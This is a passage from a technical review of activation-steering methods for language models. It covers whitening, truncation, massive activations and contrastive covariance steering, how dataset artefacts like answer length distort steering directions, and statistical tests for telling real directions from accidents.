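where *qⱼ* is the probe's coefficient along axis *j* in the new coordinates, and *λⱼ* is the variance of the original data along that axis. Using an axis with variance 100 therefore costs a hundredth as much as using one with variance 1. If an artefact varies more than the target property, the penalty pushes the probe towards the artefact. *Whitening*, which means rescaling the data to those coordinates before training, removes the discount.

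Holstege and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a genuine feature and a spurious one that was five times as large and matched the label in 90% of the training examples. For whitened data with more variables than examples, their theorem gives the probe's limiting coefficients. At the simulation's noise levels, these are 0.97 for the genuine feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, after adjusting for its larger scale.

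This result depends on the 10% of examples in which the spurious feature contradicts the label. As the match between the spurious feature and the label approaches 100%, the same formula gives both features a coefficient of about 0.5. Demonstration pairs are often close to that limit, because an artefact such as a fixed refusal phrase may appear in every positive completion and no negative one.

Results on real data were mixed. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, the only language benchmark of the three, the spurious feature is negation words, and whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature. Whitening can also turn the direction towards the artefact when the artefact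 has little variance, as in the earlier example where LDA pointed almost entirely along it.

### Keeping fewer components or fewer entries

Another remedy is to reduce the activations to their first *k* principal components before running CCA. With a single label, the resulting direction is

*w* = *UₖΛₖ*⁻¹*Uₖᵀv*

where the columns of *Uₖ* are the first *k* principal axes and *Λₖ* holds their variances. CCA then has only *k* variances to estimate instead of thousands, which greatly reduces sampling error. The method assumes that the target property lies along the axes with the most variance, although the labels play no part in choosing them.

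That assumption can fail completely. Suppose one activation entry encodes topic and equals 10 or −10, while another encodes truth and equals 1 or −1, independently of topic. Topic accounts for 100/101, or just over 99%, of the variance. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance keeps only the topic axis, on which true and untrue completions have the same average. The rule discards the truth direction, and adding more pairs would not change that.

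The choice of *k* therefore matters, and the best value differs between methods. In the UK Biobank data, Helmer and colleagues found that the strength of the CCA association levelled off at about 20 to 40 brain-imaging components, while PLS needed only 5 to 10. They advise against any fixed number. Keeping fewer components reduces the number of samples required, but dropping a relevant one weakens the association, which increases the number required.

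Sparse methods instead limit the number of non-zero entries in the weight vectors. Sparse PLS chooses weight vectors *w* and *c* to maximise *wᵀC_xy c*, where *C_xy* is the cross-covariance matrix, while limiting both their lengths and the sums of their entries' absolute values. Sparse CCA adds the same kind of limit to CCA. For PLS with one label, the solution shrinks each entry of the difference of means towards zero by a fixed amount and sets entries with magnitudes below that amount to zero.

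This works well only if the target property occupies few entries. Suppose the true shift has length 10 in a 4,096-entry space, and sampling noise adds error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each entry. The plain difference of means then has a cosine of 0.36 with the true shift. If the shift occupies only 16 entries, moving every entry 1.2 towards zero raises the cosine to 0.95. If a shift of the same length is spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, the cosine falls below 0.05, because almost everything left is noise. Helmer and colleagues likewise found that how well sparse CCA works may depend on the true pattern of weights. The procedure also easily preserves an artefact confined to a few entries.

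Truncating the singular values of a cross-covariance matrix keeps the *k* strongest pairs of directions and discards the rest, as the threshold *K* does in SEA. This helps if the discarded components are mostly noise, but it also keeps any strong artefact and may discard a weak target property. With a single label there is only one component, so truncation has nothing to remove.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. They multiply activations by the matrix

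*R*(*R* + *α*⁻²*I*)⁻¹

where *R* contains the average products of the activation entries. A direction with average squared size *λ* keeps a fraction *λ*/(*λ* + *α*⁻²) of its length. At *α* = 0.1, the setting that usually worked best, a direction with *λ* = 100 keeps half and one with *λ* = 1 keeps about 1%. The gradual cut-off makes the result less sensitive to the exact choice of threshold, but it still favours large directions.

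Truncation poses less risk to the target property if it applies only to variation around the average shift. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) computes separate steering vectors between clusters of activations, writes each as the average vector plus principal components, and truncates the components. This leaves the average shift unchanged, including any artefacts in it.

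### Massive activations

In many language models, early layers produce enormous values in a few entries of a few tokens' activations. These *massive activations* are part of how the models work, because they turn some tokens into *attention sinks*, which attract attention largely regardless of content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect of massive activations on ten models and found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

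A rule that keeps 99% of the variance would therefore keep only one component in Qwen-2.5-7B, because the first component holds 99.9% of it. Delisle and Tan found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

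The size of the problem depends on which activations a researcher collects. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 93% to 94% in earlier layers and 11% in the last layer.

Massive activations can also turn a difference in length into a large part of a steering direction. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 along the massive axis and all the others have values near zero. The average over all tokens is then about 25 for a 40-token text and 20 for a 50-token text. If untruthful answers are consistently shorter by this much, the difference of means contains a shift of about 5 along this axis, even though the first token is identical on both sides. Using only the last token's activation avoids this problem, unless that token is an attention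 sink.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the activation re-enters the model. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, whitening recovered the variance outside the first component about as well, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

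The corrected features were also somewhat better for interventions. Delisle and Tan changed five features at a time to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 7.1% on GPT-2 and 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2.0% on Qwen. They did not test directions from demonstration pairs, but a principal component computed from uncentred activations would have the same problem.

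Adding the component back is essential because the model still depends on its attention sinks. A researcher can ignore the dominant direction when estimating a steering direction, but deleting it from the running model may do serious damage.

### Mean-centring and a protected direction

Mean-centring, which subtracts an average that all the examples share, matters most for methods that start from one set of examples instead of two. The average activation over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming capital cities, reflects both the task and what those prompts share with ordinary text. When Postmus and Abreu centred such averages, the accuracy of additive steering on GPT-J rose from 32% to 64% for capital cities and from 21% to 31% for antonyms.

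Subtracting the same average from both sides doesn't change a difference of means, because the average cancels. Centring the paired differences, however, removes the difference of means itself, as explained earlier.

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) use a related operation to protect part of the model. Their method, Projection Filter for Subspaces (ProFS), reduces toxic language by permanently editing the model's weights. They model each toxic activation as the sum of a multiple of the average activation *μ*, a toxic part, a part that depends on context, and noise. The paired non-toxic activation has the same context part but no toxic part.

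The method has three steps:

1. Subtract each non-toxic activation from its toxic partner, which should cancel the context.
2. Remove the component along *μ*, computed from the non-toxic texts, from every difference.
3. Find the leading *k* singular vectors of the remaining differences and project them out of the weights that write to the residual stream in the upper layers.

The second step is necessary because the first singular vector of the raw differences was numerically equal to *μ*, which corresponded to commas, "the" and other frequent tokens. With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 29.7 to 32.5. Without the second step, the toxicity score fell further, to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

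Subtraction did not cancel the context completely. After the second step, the first two singular vectors corresponded mostly to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to general topical words such as "disclaimer" and "nation". Uppaal and colleagues used *k* = 2 for GPT-2 and *k* = 10 for larger models, and they warn that such methods are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors.

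As with the uncentred principal component, the signs of the differences don't matter, so ProFS is almost unaffected when half of the labels are reversed. This is useful when annotators disagree about what is toxic. But it also means the method finds whatever varies most between partners, after removing *μ*, whether or not that is toxicity. The non-toxic texts came from Wikipedia and a language model generated the toxic ones, so the result could also include a difference in style.

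### Contrastive Covariance Steering

ProFS protects one direction that the researcher specifies in advance. Contrastive Covariance Steering, which Xenos and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses examples of other concepts to work out which directions to remove. (It is unrelated to Contrast-Consistent Search, a truth-probing method with the same initials.)

The method starts with several classes of text, such as one for each emotion. Let *μ_c* be the average activation of class *c*. The *grand mean*, *μ_G*, is the average of these class averages, and *δ_c* = *μ_c* − *μ_G* is the displacement of class *c* from it. The *scatter matrix* of a class measures its spread around the grand mean instead of around its own average:

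*S_c* = (1/*n_c*) Σ (*h* − *μ_G*)(*h* − *μ_G*)*ᵀ* = *Σ_c* + *δ_cδ_cᵀ*

where *Σ_c* is the covariance within the class. A class therefore has a large scatter along a direction if its members vary along it or if the whole class is displaced along it.

For a target class *t*, the next step is to subtract the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight *r*:

*A_t* = *S_t* − *r* · average of *S_c* over the other classes

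The *k* eigenvectors of *A_t* with the largest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix *W*. They span the *k*-dimensional subspace in which the target's scatter exceeds the weighted scatter of the other classes by the most. The steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in this subspace:

*v_t* = *WWᵀδ_t*

During generation, Xenos and colleagues add this vector at one layer, scaled to a fraction of each token's activation length.

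### Removing a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by adding an artefact to the data for ten AxBench concepts. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They then compared each steering vector with the direction of that topic.

| Method | Cosine with the planted topic | Score with the planted topic | Share of balanced score kept |
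|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean, unprojected | 0.849 | 0.306 | 54% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.071 | 0.543 | 88% |

The unprojected vector mostly represented topic, and its score fell by 46%, from 0.565. Contrastive Covariance Steering removed nearly all of the topic without topic labels. It scored close to the 0.583 of a version that used the labels to delete the topic direction.

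A small example shows why the other classes matter. Suppose the target concept adds 1 along its own axis, and the planted topic adds 2 along another. The topic appears in 90% of the target's examples and in 20% of the examples in each of many other classes. The target's displacement is then (1, 1.4), which has a cosine of 0.81 with the topic axis. Along the topic axis, the target's scatter is 2.32 and that of each other class is 0.64. Keeping one eigenvector gives these results:

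| Weight *r* | Cosine with the topic axis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.08 |

At *r* = 1 the projection removes almost nothing, because the target's own displacement makes its scatter along the topic axis larger than that of the other classes. A higher weight removes the topic because the other classes also vary along that axis. In the main AxBench tests, Xenos and colleagues chose *r* separately for each concept, often between 3 and 10 and occasionally 100 or more.

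Now suppose the artefact appears in every target example and in no other class. The other classes have no scatter along its axis, so there is nothing to subtract, however large *r* is. The target's scatter has a single leading eigenvector along (1, 2), which is the concept plus the artefact, and the projection leaves the displacement unchanged. A closing phrase that appears only in truthful answers would survive this way. Removing it would require other classes in which only some examples contain the phrase.

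### Benchmark results

Contrastive Covariance Steering outperformed all six other activation-steering methods in every comparison, across three models and four benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench (0–2) | Personality | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components of the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
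| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, *k* = 32 and *r* = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Tuning accounts for some of the method's lead. Xenos and colleagues chose *k* and *r* by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, whereas the only setting for the difference of means is its strength. With *k* and *r* fixed, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On AxBench, a plain instruction in the prompt did better than any of the steering methods.

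The projection itself also raised AxBench scores, by 0.28 to 0.36 points when applied to the ordinary difference of means and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to the displacement from the grand mean. Most of the benefit came from adding the first 5 to 10 other concepts. Scores peaked at 20 concepts and were lower at 50, perhaps because a larger pool includes concepts that resemble the target. In a blind study, 23 raters preferred the method's responses over each alternative's on 58% to 67% of the instructions. In 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell only from 93% to 80%.

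Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the scatter matrices can become unreliable with very few examples per concept. Restricting the vector to a few dimensions discards much of the noise in the displacement. But the displacement also helps determine which dimensions to keep, so some of the noise remains.

The TruthfulQA result needs a different explanation from the planted-topic experiment if truthful and untruthful sentences are the only two classes, as the description of the data suggests. The grand mean is then halfway between the two averages, so both classes have the same *δδᵀ*, and

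*A_t* = *Σ_t* − *rΣ_u* + (1 − *r*)*δδᵀ*

where *u* is the untruthful class. At *r* = 1, the value selected in five of six cases, the average shift disappears from *A_t*. The subspace then depends only on how the spread of truthful sentences differs from that of untruthful ones, and there is no third class to reveal which variation is irrelevant.

The way TruthfulQA is scored may explain part of the gain. The score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model loses points for declining to answer. When asked who collects baby teeth from under pillows, Qwen3-8B replied "I have no comment" both without steering and with difference-of-means steering. With Contrastive Covariance Steering, it answered that some people believe in fairies who collect them but that this is a myth. All three replies counted as truthful, but only the last as informative.

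## How artefacts of the examples enter a direction

How much of a steering direction comes from an artefact depends on how far the artefact moves an activation and how much more often it occurs on one side of the pairs than on the other. Researchers can control only the second, when they build the dataset, because the first is a property of the model.

### Splitting the mean difference

Treat the activation of a completion as a sum of contributions. The target property adds *t*, and each other feature *k*, where present, adds a shift *aₖ*. If feature *k* occurs in a share *pₖ⁺* of the positive completions and *pₖ⁻* of the negative ones, the difference of means over unlimited pairs is

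*v* = *t* + Σ (*pₖ⁺* − *pₖ⁻*) *aₖ*

The sum is the earlier artefact term *b*, written out by feature. A feature contributes nothing if it is equally common in positive and negative completions, however strongly it moves activations, and contributes its whole shift, just as the target does, if it appears in every positive completion and no negative one. For a graded feature such as the number of tokens, the sum uses the difference between its average values in the two sets instead of the difference between the shares of completions that have it.

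The formula assumes that a feature shifts true and untrue completions equally. If hedging shifts true completions by *a⁺* and untrue ones by *a⁻*, its contribution is *p⁺a⁺* − *p⁻a⁻*, which can be non-zero even when hedging is equally common in both.

As explained earlier, pairing cancels whatever comes from the prompt, such as the topic, difficulty and language of the question. Features of the completions can still be unequal:

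- Length and hedging, if correct answers need more qualification.
- Fluency, if someone edited true answers to make them false.
- The answer letter, if the correct option is more often A.
- The final token, which matters a great deal when researchers read the activation there.
- Authorship, if people wrote one side and a language model wrote the other.

In discussing who writes the examples, Bodin and colleagues point out that the error in the vector is the difference between the errors in the two averages. An unusual style therefore cancels if both sets of examples share it, but remains in the vector in full if only one set has it.

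*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. An age direction came from paired prompts such as "a young woman" and "a old man", which differed in gender as well as age. Steering the age of the person in the picture then changed their gender too.

### A worked example with answer length

Suppose 80% of the positive completions are long, but only 30% of the negative ones are. Suppose also that the target shift has magnitude 4, the shift from a short completion to a long one has magnitude 6, and the two are perpendicular. Completion length then contributes a component of magnitude (0.8 − 0.3) × 6 = 3 to the difference of means, whose total magnitude is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

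Answer length accounts for 36% of the squared length of this direction, which lies 37 degrees from the target shift. Adding the direction at strength 1 moves an activation by the full target shift and halfway from a short completion to a long one. If the shares were 55% and 45% instead, answer length would account for only 2%. Small imbalances have little effect because the artefact's contribution depends on the square of the imbalance.

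Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help remove an artefact. The table uses the earlier formula for sampling error, with the squared length of *v* equal to a tenth of the total variance of the pair differences.

| Pairs | Cosine between two independent estimates | Angle with the target shift | Typical length imbalance in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 47° | 0.50 ± 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 38° | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
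| 2,500 | 0.996 | 37° | 0.50 ± 0.01 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 250 to 2,500 makes the estimate almost perfectly reproducible but moves it only one degree closer to the target. The imbalance also becomes more certain, but it settles at 0.50 rather than zero.

Something similar may explain a result of Braun, who put an instruction before each question, encouraging the behaviour in the positive prompts and discouraging it in the negative ones. When the prompts stopped before the answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets, far fewer than with answer letters. Much of the difference between the positive and negative prompts was presumably the wording of the instructions, which recurs from pair to pair. The resulting vectors steered no better than the others.

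### The first systematic test

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They used difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets, most of them sets of 1,000 questions that a language model had written about a persona or an attitude. They computed each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the rest. The two main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

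Every question had two options, marked A and B, and in many datasets the options were "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues randomised which letter and which word went with the positive answer, to keep both out of the vector. They subtracted the model's score for the negative answer from its score for the positive one at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The slope of a line through these differences is the *steerability*, and a negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

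Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Much of this variation was associated with the answer format. Steering generally worked better when the positive answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". When the answers were letters, the one that worked better depended on the dataset. It was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset on self-awareness.

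This can happen even if the average steerability is positive. Suppose that, per unit of strength, a vector raises the score of the positive answer by *g* and the score of A relative to B by *c*. Questions whose positive answer is A then have a steerability of *g* + *c*, and the others *g* − *c*. In a balanced test set with *g* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, half of the questions have a steerability of 1.3 and the other half −0.3, but the average is still 0.5 because *c* cancels. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of this kind in some of the datasets that were hard to steer.

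It is less clear why *c* should differ from zero after randomisation. With equal numbers of each letter, the letter's own shift cancels, and the difference of means is exactly the average of the positive-minus-negative shift read at A and the one read at B. But this describes only what the vector contains, not how later layers respond to it. Tan and colleagues also read activations at the answer letter but added the vector one step earlier, where the model is about to choose a letter. They did not find the cause and concluded that simple balancing of the dataset can't fix the problem. The known biases also left much of the variation in many datasets unexplained.

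They then tested whether vectors still worked after a change of prompt. For example, for a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, they added a sentence asserting or denying that belief to the system prompt or the user's message. Across datasets, steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but average steerability fell. The added sentence is the same for both answers, so its contribution would cancel in a paired difference. The fall is therefore evidence that the context changes either the target shift or the model's response to the vector. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, but this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the gap in behaviour and the quality of transfer).

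Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But nearly every behaviour had only one dataset, so their design can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the behaviour, and some behaviours may be easier to steer whatever dataset is used.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

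Braun repeated the test on 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Changing the type of prompt didn't solve this, as the share was between 29% and 43% for all seven types that Braun compared, although the cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If better prompts don't make steering more reliable, artefacts of the prompt format can't be the only cause. Braun's explanation is that a single straight line approximates some behaviours poorly.

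Bodin and colleagues kept the behaviour fixed and varied the dataset, computing refusal vectors from seven sources. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of responses that a vector could flip ranged from 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the source. The same three sources did best and the same one did worst on Tülu-3-8B. The source therefore matters even when the behaviour is fixed, although the agreement between the two models would be less informative if the vectors for both came from the same random draws.

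A larger correlational study, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026), supports the link between dataset and steerability, using 38 datasets and six models. The ratio of the squared length of the difference of means to the total variance within the two classes had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In simulated activations with a known target direction, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the target.

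The simulation leaves out artefacts, because its other features are random noise with the same distribution on both sides. A feature that was distributed unevenly between the sides would raise the ratio and pull the vector away from the target. In the worked example, the length imbalance increases the squared length of *v* from 16 to 25, which raises the ratio by more than half, and lowers the cosine with the target from 1 to 0.8. A high ratio is good evidence that a vector will have a consistent effect, but much weaker evidence of what that effect will be.

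*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering carries over to other models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It covered three methods: DoLa, the layer-comparison method from the SEA tests; *function vectors*, which sum the average outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task; and *task vectors*, which reuse the activation from one such prompt. None of these methods is a difference of means over pairs.

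Even after a search over layers, heads and strengths, function vectors recovered 90% of the accuracy of five-shot prompting in only 52% of the combinations of model and task. Task vectors did so in 35%. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in architecture and in the stages of training, but found no convincing pattern. The same tasks gave very different results in different models, which qualifies the claim that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The two findings are compatible, because models can agree on which datasets are easiest to steer and still differ in how well steering works overall.

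Da Silva and colleagues also found a length artefact in how a method was evaluated. The original evaluation of DoLa added up scores that were not proper log-probabilities, so the number of tokens in an answer could raise or lower its score. With correct scoring, DoLa's MC2 score for the first 7B Llama model fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The unsteered model scored 0.41, so about half of the reported gain disappeared. An uneven feature in the test answers can inflate a method's score, just as an uneven feature in the contrastive pairs can distort a direction.

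*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) has the clearest case of an artefact dominating a direction. A Llama model had to decide whether a premise entails or contradicts a statement. It answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly every entailment right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the average difference between successes and failures. Success almost coincided with the label, so the label's coefficient in the formula was close to its maximum.

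When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradictions, it appeared to repair the failure completely. On entailments, it reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and produced 298 false contradictions in 500 items. Adding it only at the final label token gave the full repair, while adding it only during the model's reasoning gave none. They conclude that the vector changes the label but not the logic. Their results at other strengths are harder to interpret, because they write that no strength repairs contradictions without damaging entailments, but their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.

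### Designs that reduce artefacts

*Counterbalancing* sets a coefficient in the formula to zero by construction. The simplest form assigns each letter to the positive answer in exactly half of the pairs. Exact halves are better than random assignment, which can leave an imbalance by chance. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, but this isn't always possible. Their own model classified no contradictions correctly, so there were none to put on the positive side.

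Questions also need equal weights when a dataset has several answers per question. Suppose one question has five true answers and one false, and another has one true and five false. If the answers are pooled, the first question makes up 5/6 of the positive examples and 1/6 of the negative ones, so its topic enters the direction with a coefficient of 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this by computing a separate contrast for each question and averaging the contrasts with equal weight.

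*Matching* removes the imbalance by selecting examples. The worked example has 80 long and 20 short positive completions, and 30 long and 70 short negative ones. Keeping 30 long and 20 short completions on each side removes the length term but discards half of the data. Computing the difference of means separately for long and short completions, then averaging the two results, also removes the length term and uses all the data. If the noise on the two sides is independent, this estimate is as precise as one from about 73 matched pairs, compared with the 50 pairs that matching keeps.

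Both approaches need some overlap between the two sides of the contrast. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared activations for mathematical reasoning and factual recall, and token length alone predicted the label very strongly. Strict length matching left only 20 usable examples. A larger control set reduced the length difference, but the two sides still differed in vocabulary and subject. Writing matched examples from the start is easier than finding them afterwards. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, and the pairs are matched for length, topic and syntax.

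*Minimal pairs* are the most closely matched examples. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to supply 100 subjects for a fixed template, which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The sentences in each pair have identical length, syntax and topic, but every pair differs by the same two words, so anything peculiar to "happy" and "sad" as words has a coefficient of 1. Using 100 subjects reduces the noise from the subjects but not the effect of the two words. Varying the template and the vocabulary makes each pair noisier, but averages out the peculiarities of any one wording.

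Collecting pairs from several independent sources also reduces artefacts that nobody has thought of. If each source has an unrelated artefact of the same size, averaging over *k* sources divides the artefact's length by √*k*. In the worked example, four such sources would reduce the artefact from 3 to 1.5 and the angle from 37 degrees to 21.

Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write stories, and the directions computed from each model's stories have a cosine of about 0.87. This implies that each direction lies about 21 degrees from the component they share. Averaging the two reduces the angle to about 15 degrees, and averaging directions from four equally different writers would reduce it to about 11. For artefacts that differ between sources, the sample size is therefore the number of sources, not the number of pairs. Averaging doesn't reduce an artefact common to all the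 sources, such as longer true answers.

Some methods try to remove artefacts after the pairs have been built. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each positive token's activation with the most similar negative activation before subtracting. This should cancel whatever dominates the similarity, which may be topic or position in the text, but it can't cancel a fixed closing phrase that appears on only one side, because the phrase has no match on the other. Xenos and colleagues tested a contrastive projection on a planted topic, but that method needs other classes in which the artefact varies.

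### The case for tolerating artefacts

An impure direction can still be useful. In the worked example, *v* contains the whole target shift, so steering with it moves an activation just as far towards the target as the pure shift would. It also tends to make answers longer, which may not matter. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument from tests of five traits on two models. Vectors that pointed in clearly different directions produced equivalent behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show that a vector represents a particular concept. The paper calls this limitation "representational, not functional", and steering still worked reliably in its tests.

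Some supposed artefacts may also be part of the property. A correct answer often needs a qualification, which takes extra words, so truthfulness can make answers longer. Matching on length would then compare true answers that need no qualification with padded false ones, and it could remove part of what makes answers truthful. Insults are a clearer case, since a toxicity direction without insulting vocabulary would miss much of what people mean by toxicity. A reasonable criterion is whether the property can occur without the feature. "No" can be a complete and truthful answer, so length is separable from truthfulness even if the two often occur together.

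Whether an impurity is tolerable also depends on how the direction is used. Yuan and Vlachos's vector was harmless as long as they applied it only to contradictions, but restricting it this way requires knowing the answer in advance. A direction that steers acceptably can also fail as a detector. If a researcher scores activations along the direction in the worked example, true answers score 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 higher than false ones, and long answers score 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 higher than short ones. A long false answer would therefore score higher, on average, than a short true one.

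## Tests that can tell a real direction from an accident

Testing the direction from the length example on more pairs from the same dataset, using only their truth labels, can't show whether it tracks truth or length, because most of the true answers in those pairs are long too. Such a test can still rule out other accidents, such as a chance difference or a layer chosen to suit the test data. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

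| Test | Chance difference | Unstable direction | Overfitted settings | Artefact of one source | Artefact of every source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign flips | Detects | Misses | Detects if every run repeats the tuning | Misses | Misses |
| Disjoint halves | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Nested cross-validation | Detects | Partly | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Leaving one dataset out | Detects | Partly | Detects | Detects | Misses |
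| Conflicting examples | Detects | Partly | Detects if kept out of the tuning | Detects if anticipated | Detects if anticipated |

### Flipping the signs of the pairs

Suppose the two sides of the pairs don't differ systematically. Swapping the positive and negative labels within a pair then makes no difference on average, so *dᵢ* and −*dᵢ* are equally likely. A permutation test compares the real labels with random swaps:

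1. Compute the length of the average difference.
2. Give each *dᵢ* a random sign, recompute the length, and repeat this 999 times.
3. The *p*-value is the share of the 1,000 lengths, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

Random signs make the average shift cancel, so the expected squared length is (*T* + ‖*v*‖²)/*n*, compared with ‖*v*‖² + *T*/*n* for the original direction. With 25 pairs and *s* = 0.1, these are 0.044*T* and 0.14*T*, so the original's expected squared length is about three times that of a direction computed with random signs.

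The test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. Five pairs have 32 sign patterns, but reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged, so there are only 16 different lengths and the *p*-value can't fall below 1/16, or about 0.06.

The statistic also has to depend on the signs of the differences. Flipping them changes neither the uncentred principal component nor its eigenvalue, so a researcher can instead test the average score of the differences along that component.

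The test must repeat every step that used the labels for each set of flipped signs. If the researcher picked the best of 32 layers, the test must also pick the best layer for each set. This takes little compute for statistics based on stored activations. If each run requires new text from the model, 19 sets are enough to reach the 5% level.

A small *p*-value is evidence that *t* + *b* is not zero. A closing phrase that appears only in truthful answers would produce a small *p*-value even if the activations contained no information about truth.

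A related control replaces the direction with random directions of the same length, to measure how much any shift of that size would do. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) used models that turn a sentence into a single vector, shifted the vectors along a trained classifier's direction, and recorded how much accuracy the classifier lost. The loss was 10.8 times as large as with random directions on artificial sentences about sentiment, but only 1.3 times as large on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

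### Comparing disjoint halves

To measure stability, split the pairs into random halves, compute a direction from each half, and take the signed cosine *c* between them. The earlier formula for sampling error then gives the squared cosine between the direction from all the pairs and the direction from unlimited pairs:

cos² = 2*c* / (1 + *c*)

If the halves agree at *c* = 0.80, the squared cosine is 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 and the cosine is 0.94. Averaging *c* over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

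The halves must not share pairs, because shared pairs make the two directions similar even when the differences are pure noise. For example, removing one of 25 such differences leaves a direction whose cosine with the original is still 0.98. Similarity after removing one pair is therefore almost no evidence of stability, although a large change is a clear warning.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 pairs varied too much to show differences between types of prompt. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors for the same type of prompt had cosine similarities above 0.99. However, each dataset has only 1,000 questions, so two random draws of that size would share about a fifth to a half of their pairs, which raises the similarity.

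When a method returns several components, each one needs its own check. *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks* used regularised, sparse CCA and found four components that linked psychiatric symptoms to brain connectivity. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 336 people held out of the first. The symptom loadings from the two samples correlated at 0.85 for the psychosis component, but only 0.23 for the mood component.

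A high cosine between halves rules out large sampling error only if the pairs are independent. It also can't show that the direction is the intended one, since Helmer and colleagues found that PLS weights can be stable and wrong.

### Cross-validation without leakage

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, or *folds*. It computes a direction from all the folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold. *Leakage* occurs when information about the test fold influences the computed direction.

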